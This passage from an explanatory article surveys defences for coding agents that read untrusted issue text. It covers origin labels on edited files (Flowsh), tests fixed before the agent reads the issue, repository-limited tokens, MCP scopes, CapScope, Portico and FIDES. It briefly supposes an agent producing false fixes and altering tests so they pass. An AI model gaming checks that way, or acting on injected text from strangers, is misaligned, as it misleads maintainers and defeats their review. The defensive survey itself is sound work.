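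Labels could still help reviewers. Flowsh stores a label with each file, so a review tool could flag the edits the agent made after reading strangers' text, and a maintainer could examine those more closely. Tests written before the agent read the issue would also catch some false fixes, as long as the agent couldn't change the tests.

### What developers can use now

Narrow tokens are available today, as are MCP scopes where a server offers them, but permissions that depend on the task or the data's origin are mostly still research. Kim and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that current coding agents rely mainly on approval requests and on sandboxes with fixed lists of permitted files and destinations. Flowsh is a Linux prototype that its developers tested in an agent built with GitHub's Copilot software kit. CapScope is an extension to Pi, an open-source coding agent. Santos-Grueiro has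 packaged Portico's rules as an MCP server that other agents can use, and Microsoft has published a FIDES tutorial with code.

For the developer of the date library, a token limited to that repository is therefore the most practical of these protections. It needs no labels or task contract, and the agent can still read the whole issue and change its plan as it works. A developer whose fixes regularly involve both strangers' issues and private repositories would gain more from origin tracking, but would have to approve more of the agent's actions.
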